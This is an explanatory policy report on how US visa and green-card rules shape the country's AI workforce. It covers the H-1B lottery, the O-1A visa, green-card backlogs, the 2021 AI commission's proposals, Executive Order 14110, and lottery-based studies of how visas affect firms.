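# US immigration policy as an instrument of national AI strategy

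## How does a foreign AI researcher get to work in the United States?

Immigration policy has become part of US AI strategy because American universities and AI companies depend heavily on people from abroad. According to the Institute for Progress' *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025), foreign nationals earned more than half of US doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics from 2015 through 2017, and foreign-born graduates earn most computer science doctorates. Since 2021, commissions, presidents and members of Congress have argued over whether the United States should use visas to gain an advantage in AI, and who should get them. Admitting a few hundred leading scientists is a different policy from admitting tens of thousands of programmers, but the same visa category often serves both groups. A commission in 2021 and an executive order in 2023 favored easier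 immigration. Since September 2025, the Trump administration has made the main work visa harder to get.

Foreign AI researchers use the same immigration categories as other professionals, because no US visa is specific to AI. Congress last changed the laws behind these categories substantially in 1990 and 2000. Temporary visas let a person study or work for a set period, usually at one school or for one employer. A green card (lawful permanent residence) lets the holder stay indefinitely, work for anyone or start a company. Most people begin with a temporary visa and spend years trying to get a green card.

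Most of the yearly numbers below come from *Aligning High-Skilled Immigration Policy with National Strategy* (Neufeld 2025). Jeremy Neufeld directs immigration policy at the Institute for Progress, a think tank that argues for more high-skilled immigration, but most of the counts are official. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) is the part of the Department of Homeland Security that rules on applications.

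| Route | Who decides | What the applicant or employer must show | Yearly number | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-1 student visa | State Department consular officer | Admission to a certified school; intention to return home | 350,000 to 400,000 new students; no cap | The course of study |
| Optional Practical Training (OPT) | USCIS | Work related to the degree | About half of F-1 graduates; no cap | One year, or three in STEM fields |
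| H-1B | Labor Department on wages, then USCIS | A job that normally needs a degree in a specific field | About 120,000, of which 85,000 are cap-subject | Three years, renewable once; longer for people waiting for a green card |
| O-1A | USCIS | "Extraordinary ability" in science, education, business or athletics | About 10,000; no cap | Three years, then one-year renewals |
| Employment-based green card (EB-1, EB-2, EB-3) | Labor Department in most EB-2 and EB-3 cases, then USCIS | EB-1: top researchers and some managers; EB-2: advanced degree or exceptional ability; EB-3: other workers | About 40,000 in each category, family members included | Permanent |
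| National interest waiver | USCIS | EB-2 qualifications and work of national importance | Part of the EB-2 total | Permanent |

Most foreign postdoctoral researchers hold a J-1 exchange visa, for up to five years. A minority of J-1 holders must go home for two years before they can get a work visa or a green card.

### From a doctorate to a startup

An Indian citizen, born in India, who finished a doctorate in machine learning at a US university in May 2025 could join a startup that summer under Optional Practical Training (OPT). OPT has no quota, and because her degree is in a STEM field, she can keep the job until the summer of 2028. Her path is common. In *Keeping our Promises*, his testimony to Congress's Joint Economic Committee, Neufeld (2026) put the share of foreign STEM graduates who go straight into OPT at 64 percent, and the share of STEM OPT participants who eventually get an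 H-1B at 52 percent.

To hire a foreign AI researcher on an H-1B visa, a startup registers her with USCIS in March 2026 and pays a fee, which the law firm Cozen O'Connor listed as $215 in *FY2027 H-1B Lottery Registration Period Announced*. In spring 2025, by Neufeld's count, employers submitted more than 358,000 registrations for the 85,000 places available under the cap.

Her chances in the H-1B lottery now depend on her salary. The Labor Department sets four prevailing wage levels for each occupation and area, from Level I for beginners to Level IV for the most experienced. Under a rule that the Department of Homeland Security (2025) put into force in February 2026, a Level I registration gets one entry in the lottery, rising to four for Level IV. An H-1B employer also may not pay less than the level that fits the job, a requirement meant to stop employers from using foreign workers to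 undercut American ones. Level I is at about the 17th percentile of comparable local wages, according to IANS's *US report flags sweeping H-1B restrictions* (2026), a news agency's summary of a congressional research report. Before the startup can petition for her, it must attest, in a form that the Labor Department certifies, that hiring her will not harm the wages and working conditions of similar US workers (American Immigration Council, 2025).

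The law firm Akin Gump estimated the odds of selection in advance at roughly 61 percent for Level IV, 46 percent for Level III and 31 percent for Level II, according to Particle.news' *DHS Finalizes Wage-Weighted H-1B Selection for FY 2027*. The same calculation gives Level I about 15 percent. If the startup's salary puts her at Level II and the odds hold, she has about a two-in-three chance of being selected at least once in the three springs before her OPT runs out (2026, 2027 and 2028). At Level I that chance would be about 39 percent, and at Level IV about 94 percent.

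Her real odds may be somewhat better. With a US doctorate, she can also compete for the 20,000 places that Congress reserved for people with US advanced degrees. The $100,000 fee on hires from abroad, which was in force that March, probably also reduced the number of competing registrations. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Effects of the New $100,000 Fee and Wage-Weighted Lottery* (2026) projected that only 58 to 73 percent of registrations would still reach the lottery. Her own employer did not owe the fee because she was already in the country.

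In the H-1B lottery for fiscal year 2027, USCIS finished the selection on March 31, gave employers 90 days from April 1 to file the full petition, and allowed jobs to start on October 1, according to the National Law Review's *USCIS Completes Fiscal Year 2027 H-1B Lottery* (2026). A researcher who won at the first attempt could therefore start work about six months after selection, while those who lost had to wait a year to try again. *H-1B FY2027* (Chowdhury, 2026) reported that by July employers had filled all 85,000 places and USCIS had ruled out a second draw.

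The visa ties her to an employer, which matters more at a startup than at Google. If the company closes, she has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave. The Department of Homeland Security has drafted a rule to abolish that grace period, according to Forum Together's *Recent Administration Policies Will Undermine the H-1B Visa Program* (2026).

If she had lost every draw, the O-1A would have been the obvious fallback. She would have needed either a major international award or evidence meeting at least three of eight criteria, including published research, original contributions of major significance, service as a judge of others' work, and high pay. A recent PhD graduate with several well-cited papers might qualify, but a very good engineer who has never published could struggle. Founders also use the O-1A because the H-1B is better suited to employees of existing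 companies. But the Institute for Progress reported that consular officers have turned down founders who could not prove they did not intend to immigrate. O-1A holders' spouses also get no work permit.

Universities, nonprofit research organizations and government research bodies are exempt from the annual H-1B cap and, as Forum Together noted, can file petitions at any time of year without entering the lottery. If a researcher leaves a university for a company, the new job is subject to the cap and she has to enter the lottery. Neufeld argued that this keeps researchers in academia who would rather work elsewhere, and cited a finding that 7 percent of foreign-born PhDs work in research roles at startups, compared with 16 percent of US-born PhDs. The gap fits his explanation, though differences in field, pay or willingness to take risks could account for some of it.

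### The green-card queue

An H-1B normally runs out after six years, so the startup soon begins the green-card process. First it advertises her job and shows the Labor Department that no qualified US worker is available. Then it petitions USCIS to classify her in EB-2, the category for people with advanced degrees. USCIS will probably approve the petition, but approval only gives her a place in line, dated from the day the startup filed with the Labor Department.

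She could instead seek a national interest waiver, which would let her petition for herself without a job offer or a search for US workers. She must show that her work has substantial merit and national importance, that she is well placed to advance it, and that the country would benefit from waiving those requirements. An AI researcher can often make that case. The waiver saves months of paperwork, but she would still wait in the same EB-2 line as applicants without one.

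The line for green cards is long because of two limits that Congress set. About 140,000 employment-based green cards are available each year, and spouses and children use more than half of them. The second limit holds each country, whatever its population, to 7 percent of the total, which in a category of 40,000 comes to about 2,800 people, plus whatever other countries leave unused. This limit is based on country of birth, so an Indian citizen born in Singapore would not be in the line for India.

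Each month the State Department publishes cutoff dates, and only people whose place in line is older than the cutoff can receive a green card. NoticeWatch's *Visa Bulletin priority dates* (2026) listed these for November 2026:

| Category | Most countries | Mainland China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| EB-1 | No wait | August 2023 | February 2023 |
| EB-2 | April 2025 | October 2021 | November 2013 |
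| EB-3 | June 2024 | January 2022 | January 2014 |

India's dates did not move in December, according to Business Today's *US Visa Bulletin December 2026* (2026), so Indians now at the front of the EB-2 line have waited 13 years. Someone who joins today will wait far longer because the line has grown. The backlog across all employment categories exceeds a million approved petitions, and Neufeld put the expected wait for a new Indian EB-2 applicant at more than 100 years. Nobody can forecast immigration law over a century, so that figure is best read as a measure of how far approved petitions exceed the available green cards. Green cards can also run out for part of a year. The State Department had used up India's EB-2 allotment for the fiscal year by late May 2026, according to Morgan Lewis's *US Department of State Releases June 2026 Visa Bulletin* (2026).

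In practice she stays on the H-1B, which USCIS will keep extending while she waits. She can change jobs if the next employer sponsors her. A child she brought from India would lose the right to stay as her dependent at 21. Her best hope is to build a strong enough record for EB-1, where the cutoff date for India is less than four years back. The university job might help, since one branch of EB-1 is for outstanding professors and researchers, but its cap exemption does not affect her place in the queue.

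If she had been born in Germany, her chances in the draw would be the same. But EB-1 has no wait, and the EB-2 cutoff is about 20 months back, so at the current pace she would become a permanent resident well before her sixth year on the H-1B. As recently as July, EB-2 had no wait for most countries, according to UT Southwestern's *July 2026 Visa Bulletin* (2026).

### Recruiting people and keeping them

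Most employment-based green cards go to people who are already in the United States (75 percent in 2023, by Neufeld's figures). Neufeld also described the H-1B visa as at least as much a tool for retaining workers as for recruiting them. The Congressional Research Service's *The H-1B Visa for Specialty Occupation Workers* reports that 69 percent of the 386,000 petitions USCIS approved in fiscal 2023 were for continuing employment. That share is a poor guide to who gets new H-1B places, because the total includes renewals.

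The Penn Wharton Budget Model estimated that, under the old random draw, former F-1 students took 43.3 percent of new H-1B places subject to the annual cap, and people with no recorded US visa took 44.5 percent. Only 5.7 percent of those selected had doctorates. The capped H-1B therefore recruited about as many people as it retained, many of them mid-career programmers from India with bachelor's degrees.

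Workers abroad accounted for about 60 percent of the pool, but by the same estimates, roughly five of every six registered doctorate holders, like the machine-learning graduate, were already in the United States. Doctorate holders made up 7.8 percent of registrations for people in the country and 1 percent of those for workers abroad.

Universities usually recruit foreign AI researchers as students, years before they start work in the United States. Neufeld quoted Mark Barteau, who chaired a National Academies committee on the subject: "The United States has a talent recruitment program. It's called graduate school." The Institute for Progress cited an estimate that 72 percent of the immigrant founders of leading US AI startups first arrived on student visas, and a survey in which 87 percent of international students who earned computer science doctorates in 2017 intended to stay. Universities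 also hire from abroad. From 2017 to 2022, Neufeld reported, they and other employers exempt from the H-1B cap brought in 14,000 PhDs from outside the country. He also noted that new international enrollment at US universities fell 17 percent in 2025, a drop that will not affect the H-1B lottery until those students would have graduated.

### Who can change the rules

Congress decides how many visas and green cards are available. It set the basic H-1B cap at 65,000 in 1990, raised it for a few years around 2000 and then let it fall back. Statute also sets the 20,000 extra H-1B places, the exemption for universities, the green-card total and the per-country limit, so no president can abolish the queue for Indian applicants by order. The Institute for Progress argues that the executive could still issue more than 300,000 green cards that Congress authorized in past years and agencies never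 used. This would shorten the queue once but would not slow its growth.

Agencies control much of the rest. USCIS decides what evidence counts as extraordinary ability or national importance, and it or the next administration can change that guidance quickly. The Labor Department sets prevailing wage levels and keeps Schedule A, the list of shortage occupations for which employers don't have to search for US workers first. OPT exists only by regulation. Congress fixed some H-1B fees in dollars but let the Department of Homeland Security set others at a level that recovers the "full costs" of its services. In *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), the department relied on that power to propose a charge of $103,265 on every cap-subject petition, which the graduate's startup would have had to pay.

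The president also claims a power to restrict entry. Section 212(f) of the Immigration and Nationality Act lets him impose on the entry of foreigners "any restrictions he may deem to be appropriate", and Section 215(a) adds a similar authority. President Trump cited both in Proclamation 10973, which created the $100,000 fee. In June 2026 a federal court in Massachusetts struck down the guidance that put the fee into effect, and the government has appealed. Even if the government wins, a power over entry mainly affects people who are still abroad. The president can use it to influence direct recruitment from other countries and, through student visas, the universities' intake, but it gives him little control over graduates who change immigration status without leaving the country.

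## What did the 2021 AI commission and the 2023 executive order try to change?

In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) asked Congress to change immigration limits that a president cannot lift. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and its vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. Congress had created the commission but passed none of its main immigration proposals. In October 2023, President Biden adopted some of the smaller proposals by executive order, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office.

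### Talent as a limited resource

The commission explained its immigration plans in *The Talent Competition*, a chapter of its March 2021 final report. It described AI talent as "a critical and limited resource" and wanted the United States to gain "a decisive majority" of it. It considered pulling experts away from competing countries "just as important" as bringing them in. On this reasoning, a researcher who moves from Beijing to California is both a gain for the United States and a loss for China.

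The commission expected a larger brain drain to force China's government either to let more scientists leave or to forbid its citizens to study and work in the United States, according to passages of its report quoted in an article on the website of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It also thought rivals would find the US advantage in attracting talent harder to copy than an advantage in money or hardware. In 2013 the United States had 15 times as many immigrant inventors as American inventors living abroad, while Canada, Germany and Britain each lost more inventors than they gained.

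Some members of Congress drew the opposite conclusion from the rivalry with China. Senator Tom Cotton wanted to keep Chinese students out of American science and technology programs. The commission agreed that China could acquire American technology through people, but called immigration restrictions "far too blunt a tool". It argued that companies that could not hire foreign researchers at home would move the research abroad, sometimes to places where secrets are harder to protect. Schmidt told Congress that Chinese researchers were the leading authors of the key AI papers and that expelling them would damage American AI.

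The brain-drain argument applies only to people who stay in the United States, because a student who returns to China takes American training home. It therefore supports expanding access to green cards more than to student visas, and the law the commission wanted centered on green cards.

### The National Security Immigration Act

The commission's boldest proposal was a green card for every foreign graduate with a STEM doctorate from an accredited American university. Graduates would need a job offer in a STEM field and vetting by the FBI and the intelligence agencies. Their green cards would not count toward the annual total or the per-country limit. The Indian machine-learning graduate who joined a startup in 2025 could have become a permanent resident without entering a lottery or waiting in the EB-2 line. The National Foundation for American Policy, a research group, estimated that the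 proposal would add about 10,000 green cards a year, according to CSET. Because it covered every accredited university, the proposal might have tempted weaker ones to sell doctorates as a route to residence.

The commission also wanted to raise the annual number of employment-based green cards from 140,000 to 280,000. It argued that workers waiting for a green card cannot easily change jobs or bargain over pay, which makes American jobs less attractive. If employers could get green cards faster, the H-1B could go back to serving temporary needs. But the chapter proposed no change to the per-country limit. Indian engineers without an American doctorate would still have waited decades, even though the line would have moved perhaps twice as fast.

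The bill would also have created two new visas. One would have given entrepreneurs a trial period to build a company if they had raised capital and could show a public benefit, above all jobs for Americans. The commission partly blamed the H-1B for keeping foreign PhDs out of startups, although they are more likely than their American peers to want to found or join one. The other visa would have been for students, researchers, founders and technologists in emerging fields, which the National Science Foundation would have listed every three years. This visa would have been exempt from the caps on other visas.

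Some of the commission's ideas needed no new law:

- USCIS could broaden the O-1 by spelling out what counts as a major publication or original work, accepting achievements in industry, and requiring fewer than three of the eight criteria. The commission had in mind top engineers who never published a major paper or finished a degree.
- The government could use and advertise the International Entrepreneur Rule, which lets founders stay on parole (a temporary permission to be in the country, short of a visa). The commission thought a statute would be better but politically out of reach.
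- USCIS could make it easier for H-1B workers to change employers, especially when a sponsor closed or shrank.

Besides its immigration proposals, the commission recommended a second National Defense Education Act, modeled on the 1958 law that followed the Soviet launch of Sputnik. It would have funded 25,000 undergraduate scholarships, 5,000 doctoral fellowships and 500 postdoctoral positions over five years, for $7.2 billion. The commission also asked states to require statistics in middle school and computer science in high school. At the doctoral level, though, the plan relied mostly on foreigners, with about 1,000 new fellowships a year compared with some 10,000 green cards.

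### Why Congress did not act

Several of these proposals went into the U.S. Citizenship Act, Biden's broad immigration bill of 2021. It never advanced, because of Republican opposition and the 60 votes needed to end debate in the Senate, according to the law firm Norris McLaughlin. Supporters of skilled immigration then turned to a bill that Congress was likely to pass, which would subsidize chip factories and help the United States compete with China.

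In February 2022 the House passed its version, the America COMPETES Act, by 222 votes to 210. *House Passes COMPETES Act, Setting Up Negotiations With Senate* (Ambrose 2022) reported that one Republican voted for it and one Democrat against. Section 80303 adopted the commission's idea and extended it. According to AAU's *USICA COMPETES Provisions Not Enacted*, the green-card limits would no longer apply to people with STEM doctorates from American research institutions or equivalent foreign ones, or to their spouses and children. Some people with master's degrees would also qualify. The Senate's bill had no such provision, so the two chambers had to negotiate whether to keep it.

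The provision had the support of an unusual coalition of industry lobbyists, China hawks and science advocates (Bordelon and Mueller, 2022, *Biden wants an industrial renaissance. He can't do it without immigration reform*). More than four dozen former national security officials wrote to congressional leaders in favor of it. Two Republican senators, John Cornyn of Texas and Todd Young of Indiana, said they were open to the idea. Nine chip companies drafted a public letter asking for green-card reform but withdrew it at the last minute.

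Opponents said the provision threatened American workers. Lisa Irving of NumbersUSA, which campaigns for lower immigration, objected in *American Competitiveness Legislation Should Help Not Hinder Americans in STEM* that the number of green cards would be unlimited and that this would hurt American workers and students. Ron Hira, a political scientist at Howard University, told Bordelon and Mueller that the shortage of STEM graduates was overblown and that companies wanted cheaper labor. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who supported the provision, conceded that this was sometimes true.

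Chuck Grassley of Iowa, the senior Republican on the Senate Judiciary Committee, stopped the green-card provision. He said in *Congress Searches for Compromise on Landmark Innovation Bill* (Ambrose, 2022) that he had come to support fast-track visas for STEM graduates but did not want to "establish the principle of doing immigration bills on other bills". He also argued that relief for a small group "weakens the possibility to get comprehensive immigration reform down the road". The administration held a classified briefing specifically for him in June, but he did not change his mind. The Senate then advanced a smaller chips bill without the green-card provision or a House plan for startup visas, according to *STEM Immigration Measure Hits Dead End as Competition Hopes Dim* (Gilmer and Kreighbaum).

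Grassley's procedural argument was weak. That same Congress enacted most of its immigration provisions through appropriations acts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Immigration Legislation and Issues in the 117th Congress* (2022). His strategic argument was stronger, since both parties were using popular immigration measures as bargaining chips. Warner admitted that Democrats had held back STEM reforms as a "sweetener" to win Republican votes for legalizing undocumented immigrants. But comprehensive reform had failed for decades, so waiting for it meant doing nothing. Amsterdam News (2024) reported that Mark Barteau, the National Academies committee chair, later called Congress's failure to separate the two issues "a self-inflicted wound".

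Bordelon and Mueller held congressional Republicans largely responsible, but a committee of the Democratic-run House also blocked a narrower amendment to the annual defense bill. Two Democrats and two Republicans offered the amendment in July 2022, and it covered only people with doctorates who would work in critical industries. Bloomberg Government's *Immigration Measure for STEM Workers Adrift After Defense Flop* reported that the House Rules Committee ruled it out of order, which Bordelon and Mueller blamed on a dispute between committees over jurisdiction.

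Even small proposals failed. The House twice approved green cards for scientists essential to national security, starting at 10 a year and rising to 100, but negotiators dropped them from the final defense bills. In 2023 Grassley said he might let his and Senator Dick Durbin's bill to overhaul the H-1B be included in another China package, but it would not have added any visas, according to Axios' *Broken immigration system imperils China competition goals* (2023). A 2024 proposal, which also did not become law, would have offered up to 5,000 conditional green cards a year to defense researchers from NATO countries and a few other partners, including India. It excluded China, and so abandoned the commission's plan to draw talent away from China.

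### What Executive Order 14110 ordered

Biden's order of October 30, 2023 dealt mainly with the safety and use of AI, but its section 5.1 covered foreign talent in AI and "other critical and emerging technologies". The American Immigration Lawyers Association's *White House Issues Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2023) reproduces that section.

| Subject | What agencies had to do | What they had only to consider | Deadline |
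|---|---|---|---|
| Visa processing | Speed up visas for AI work, study and research; keep enough appointments open | | 90 days |
| J-1 exchange visitors | | New criteria for the skills list behind the two-year return rule; an update of the 2009 list | 120 days |
| Visa renewal inside the United States | | A program for skilled workers; extending it to J-1 scholars and F-1 STEM students | 120 and 180 days |
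| Recruitment abroad | Set up a program to find top AI talent overseas, as far as law and funds allowed | | 180 days |
| O-1A, EB-1, EB-2 and startup founders | Review the rules and begin any changes the Homeland Security secretary thought necessary | | 180 days |
| H-1B | Continue the modernization rule already under way | | 180 days |
| Final step to a green card | | A rule to improve the process for AI experts and their families | 180 days |
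| Schedule A | Ask the public which AI, STEM and other occupations were short of workers | Changes to the list itself | 45 days |
| Discretionary powers | Use them to attract and support AI experts | | None |
| Information | Publish a multilingual guide and data on how AI experts had used the system | | 120 days |

The mandatory parts gave agencies wide discretion, and nothing in the section could add a green card or a capped H-1B place. The Federation of American Scientists' *Unlocking American Competitiveness* expressed hope that agencies would use their discretionary powers boldly, for example by granting parole to elite AI researchers or releasing unused green cards from past years. The administration did not release those green cards.

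### What the order produced, and what survived it

Six months after the executive order, progress was slow. Bloomberg Law's *Immigration Agency Response to AI Order Lags Despite Head Start* (2024) found that much of the agencies' progress had begun before the order. The State Department had run a pilot that let some H-1B workers renew visas without leaving the country, but did not extend it to students. David Bier of the libertarian Cato Institute suggested that the government "might be at the limit" of existing law. The larger results came in the administration's final weeks.

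The revision of the exchange-visitor list probably made the most difference to researchers. In December 2024 the State Department removed China, India and many other countries from the list. Researchers from those countries no longer had to go home for two years because of their field, although the rule still applied to people with government funding. The Federation of American Scientists counted nearly 37,000 J-1 visas for professors and scholars in 2022, almost 40 percent of them for people from China and India. Many of these visa holders would not have been subject to the rule anyway, so the number who benefited is smaller.

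The Department of Homeland Security published the H-1B modernization rule the same month, and it took effect on January 17, 2025. It widened the cap exemption to nonprofits for which research is a fundamental activity, even if not the main one. A company could now sponsor a founder who owned a controlling share. Officers also had to defer to earlier approvals when an employer asked to extend a worker's visa on the same facts. The department had proposed the rule before Biden signed the order, so it would probably have issued the rule without the order.

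The effort to update Schedule A, the Labor Department's list of occupations for which employers can skip the usual labor certification, produced the least change. The department requested information in December 2023 and took comments into May 2024, but never proposed a new list. The main part of the list has not changed since 1991. Adding AI occupations would have spared employers a process that Bloomberg Law said could take as long as 800 days, though Indian and Chinese workers would still have waited in the same green-card lines.

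Guidance on the national interest waiver had a visible effect, but it dated from January 2022, before the 2023 executive order. USCIS approved 5,600 waivers for STEM work in fiscal 2019 and 21,240 in fiscal 2023. Over the same period, total EB-2 approvals for STEM work fell slightly, from 59,950 to 57,150. Applicants were switching from employer sponsorship to the waiver, which gave them more freedom but did not increase the number of green cards.

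Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Three days later he gave agencies 180 days to identify actions taken under it that might conflict with "America's global AI dominance", and told them to suspend, revise or rescind those actions. AILA's *Executive Order on Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said it was unclear whether the O-1 and EB-2 policies would survive. The revocation ended the order's instructions to agencies, and with them any pressure to update Schedule A. It did not cancel the H-1B rule, which only another regulation can undo, and it did not by itself withdraw the J-1 list or the visa guidance. USCIS has since proposed dropping the requirement to respect earlier approvals, according to Law360's *Feds Propose More Scrutiny For Visa Extension Petitions*.

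### Is the O-1 underused or too easy to game?

The O-1A is the only uncapped work visa for top researchers that a president can make easier to get without Congress. The Biden administration tried to do this in January 2022, as part of the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Actions to Attract STEM Talent* (2022). USCIS added a chart of evidence that could satisfy each criterion in STEM fields and examples of comparable evidence an employer could offer instead, according to Morgan Lewis' *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Policy Changes to Assist Foreign Nationals in STEM* (2022). AILA noted that later guidance counted being named on a competitive government research grant in an applicant's favor. In January 2025, USCIS updated the O-1 guidance again in response to Biden's AI order, adding an example of a change of occupation within a technological field. The commission had also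 asked USCIS to lower the threshold of three criteria, but it never did.

Applications rose quickly. USCIS received 7,710 O-1A petitions in fiscal 2021, according to Mondaq's *USCIS Fact Sheet Shows Improved Adjudicatory Trends*, and Bloomberg Law reported that O-1 petitions rose nearly 30 percent in 2022. The longer series covers the whole O class, which includes artists, film crews and assistants as well as scientists. In that series, petitions grew from 20,674 in fiscal 2021 to 33,808 in fiscal 2025, and approvals from 19,329 to 29,733, according to Chowdhury (2026), in *Extraordinary ability or extraordinary marketing?*. Starting in fiscal 2021 exaggerates the growth, because the pandemic was still keeping people at home.

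The number of O-1 visas that consulates issue has risen much less. Espinoza Jaen's *How Many O‑1 Visas Are Issued Per Year?* counts about 20,000 in fiscal 2025, compared with the 15,000 to 18,000 a year that the NSCAI cited. That count leaves out people who switch to O-1 status inside the United States, such as graduates on OPT. USCIS approved 21,321 O-class petitions from October 2025 through June 2026, a slightly slower pace than the year before.

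About 10,000 people a year get an O-1A, far fewer than the foreign scientists and engineers who compete for H-1B places, and some people cite this as evidence that the visa is underused. The commission argued that many PhD graduates would qualify if USCIS counted a paper in one of their field's top five journals as a major publication. The high approval rate also suggests that qualified people are not applying, but it could equally mean that lawyers discourage unqualified people from applying.

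Lawyers for applicants say that officers without technical knowledge apply the criteria inconsistently. Jason Susser, an immigration attorney, told Bloomberg Law that the process was "still incredibly subjective", with one client approved and a similar one denied. Other critics say applicants can manufacture a record. Chowdhury described businesses that help people build a portfolio to match the criteria, and social media posts that suggest padding a résumé is enough to win approval. Johnson Myalil, a lawyer in Virginia, told her that "a few weak cases" had got through but that USCIS examined petitions rigorously.

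No source here measures how common gaming is. The O-class approval rate rose from 91.4 percent in fiscal 2021 to 93.9 percent in fiscal 2025. If weak applicants had driven the growth and officers had applied the same standard, the rate should have fallen. Either the new applicants were as good as the old ones or officers had become more lenient, which was partly the purpose of the guidance.

Since 2025, officers have become much stricter about permanent residence but only slightly stricter about the O-1. The approval rates in the table come from *USCIS Releases Q1 FY2026 Case Processing Data* (2026) by Beyond Border, a company that sells immigration services. Beyond Border labels the first row "O-1A", but the full-year figure matches Chowdhury's for the whole O class. EB-1A is the green card for extraordinary ability.

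| Category | Fiscal 2025 | July to September 2025 | October to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| O class | 93.9% | 92.7% | 91.0% |
| EB-1A | 66.9% | 53.4% | 47.5% |
| National interest waiver | 55.2% | 35.7% | 42.6% |

According to Espinoza Jaen's figures, the O-class approval rate was still about 91 percent for the nine months to June 2026, although officers asked for more evidence in almost a quarter of cases. The EB-1A approval rate kept falling and reached 32 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *Rejections Surge for Melania Trump's 'Einstein Visa' Category* (2026). Beyond Border found no change in the legal standard and attributed the denials to closer scrutiny, especially of petitions that describe a field's importance without showing what the applicant contributed. Weaker applications may also have led to some denials, since waiver filings had grown a great deal.

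Indian researchers have the most to lose from these denials, because EB-1 was their best hope of a green card within a few years.

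## Does admitting more foreign talent strengthen the United States in AI, and who bears the cost?

The 2021 commission and the Biden administration both assumed that more foreign talent would strengthen the United States in AI. The evidence is fairly good for startups that hire well-paid specialists and mixed for the ordinary H-1B employer. The cost falls mainly on American computer workers whose skills most resemble the newcomers'. Supporters tend to talk about AI researchers with doctorates, while critics tend to talk about IT staff at outsourcing companies.

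### How much of the work immigrants do

In 2021, immigrants made up 83 percent of the people in the United States who had computer science doctorates and worked mainly in research and development, or about 20,700 out of 24,800, according to *U.S. Immigration Policy and the Competition with China* (Anderson 2023). Anderson directs the National Foundation for American Policy, which favors more skilled immigration, but he calculated the figure from a National Science Foundation survey. Immigrants make up about 58 percent of all computer and mathematical scientists with doctorates, according to the National Academies' *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024). Both counts include citizens and people who arrived as children, so neither shows how many researchers depend on a visa.

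Immigrants have also helped found many leading AI companies. The Institute for Progress cites a CSET finding that 66 percent of the leading US AI startups on a 2019 Forbes list had an immigrant founder. Anderson's group put the figure at 28 of 43 top AI companies, or 65 percent. The latest count, which Neufeld gave Congress in March 2026, is 60 percent. These counts include any company with at least one immigrant founder, so immigrants' share of all founders is probably lower.

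Kraus (2025) reported in *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* that about 72 percent of elite AI researchers earned their first degree outside the United States. That figure seems to cover researchers worldwide. If so, it describes the pool from which American companies recruit rather than the people they employ.

These shares don't measure what one more visa would add. Most of the immigrants who founded AI companies had attended American universities, while the next person to get a capped H-1B is more likely to be a programmer without a doctorate. Americans would also have done some of the work if the immigrants had not come. Kraus pointed to Silicon Valley, where the foreign share of creative computer jobs rose from about 15 percent in 1980 to around 70 percent in 2005–2009. He acknowledged that this is only a correlation, and immigrants tend to move where successful companies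 are already hiring.

### What one more visa does for a company

The H-1B lottery offers a way around this problem. When a computer picks the winners at random, winning and losing companies should be alike on average in everything except luck. Economists can then attribute later differences between them to the visas.

*Give Me Your Tired, Your Poor, Your High-Skilled Labor* (Dimmock, Huang and Weisbenner, 2021) followed startups that already had outside investors. *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms* (Doran, Gelber and Isen, 2021) matched lottery results for all kinds of companies to tax records and patents. *The Impact of Immigration on Firms and Workers* (Mahajan, Morales and colleagues, 2025) used Census Bureau records, which also show where each worker was born. *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Glennon, 2020) examined whether multinationals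 moved jobs abroad.

| Study | Companies | Source of variation | Jobs | Innovation and business success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimmock and colleagues | 1,866 startups | Full lotteries for fiscal 2008, 2009, 2014 and 2015 | Not studied | More funding, successful exits and patents |
| Doran and colleagues | 2,750 companies | Partial lotteries for fiscal 2006 and 2007 | About 1.5 fewer other workers per visa | No measurable gain in patents |
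| Mahajan and colleagues | About 20,000 companies | First full lottery, in April 2007 | 0.83 more workers per visa, counting the H-1B worker | Survival 2.5 points likelier for companies that won every draw than for those that lost every draw |
| Glennon | 2,263 multinationals | Cut in the cap in 2004; lotteries of 2007 and 2008 | About 0.3 jobs abroad per unfilled visa | Not studied |

The startup results are the most relevant to AI, although the sample covers technology companies in general. Most of these startups applied for a single worker. Of those that won every draw, 48.9 percent raised new money within three years, compared with 40.6 percent of those that lost every draw. A one-standard-deviation rise in the win rate is roughly half the distance between losing every draw and winning every draw. Dimmock and colleagues found that a rise of that size increased the chance of a stock-market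 listing or a sale for at least $25 million by 1.4 percentage points, from a base of about 10 percent, and the number of patents by 5.8 percent. The funding gain came mostly from startups that offered high salaries relative to the prevailing wage, which suggests they were seeking scarce skills and not just cheap labor.

Doran and colleagues got a different result on patents. For companies with ten or fewer employees, they could rule out an increase of more than about half a percent per extra visa. Dimmock and colleagues attributed the difference to the study's design. The early lotteries covered only applications that arrived on the day the cap ran out, and a company that badly needed someone would have applied sooner. In one of those lotteries 3.8 percent of applications won and in another 98 percent did, which left few winners to study in the first and few losers to compare them with in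 the second.

Doran and colleagues addressed some of this. Companies that applied on the last day had patented more than earlier applicants and wanted workers with higher degrees. The economists still found no gain when they looked only at companies with a record of patenting, using other methods and larger samples. I don't think either side is entirely right, because venture-backed startups probably gain inventions from an extra visa, while the average H-1B employer probably gains few or none.

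 Patents are also a poor measure of AI research, much of which appears as papers or code or stays secret.

The two larger studies of employment also disagree. If each H-1B worker replaced 1.5 others, companies that won visas in the lottery would shrink, but Mahajan and colleagues found that these companies grew. They estimated that each visa reduced other employment at the company by about 0.17 jobs, and they found no net loss of American graduates. Doran and colleagues could not rule out one-for-one replacement, and thought that some of the replaced workers were foreign.

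Mahajan and colleagues probably provide the better evidence on jobs, because the lottery they studied distributed all 65,000 regular visas and involved seven times as many companies. But they had to infer from earlier paperwork how many visas each company wanted, so they repeated the analysis with the 2020 lotteries, for which they had the actual applications. They again found that winners grew without a significant loss of American workers.

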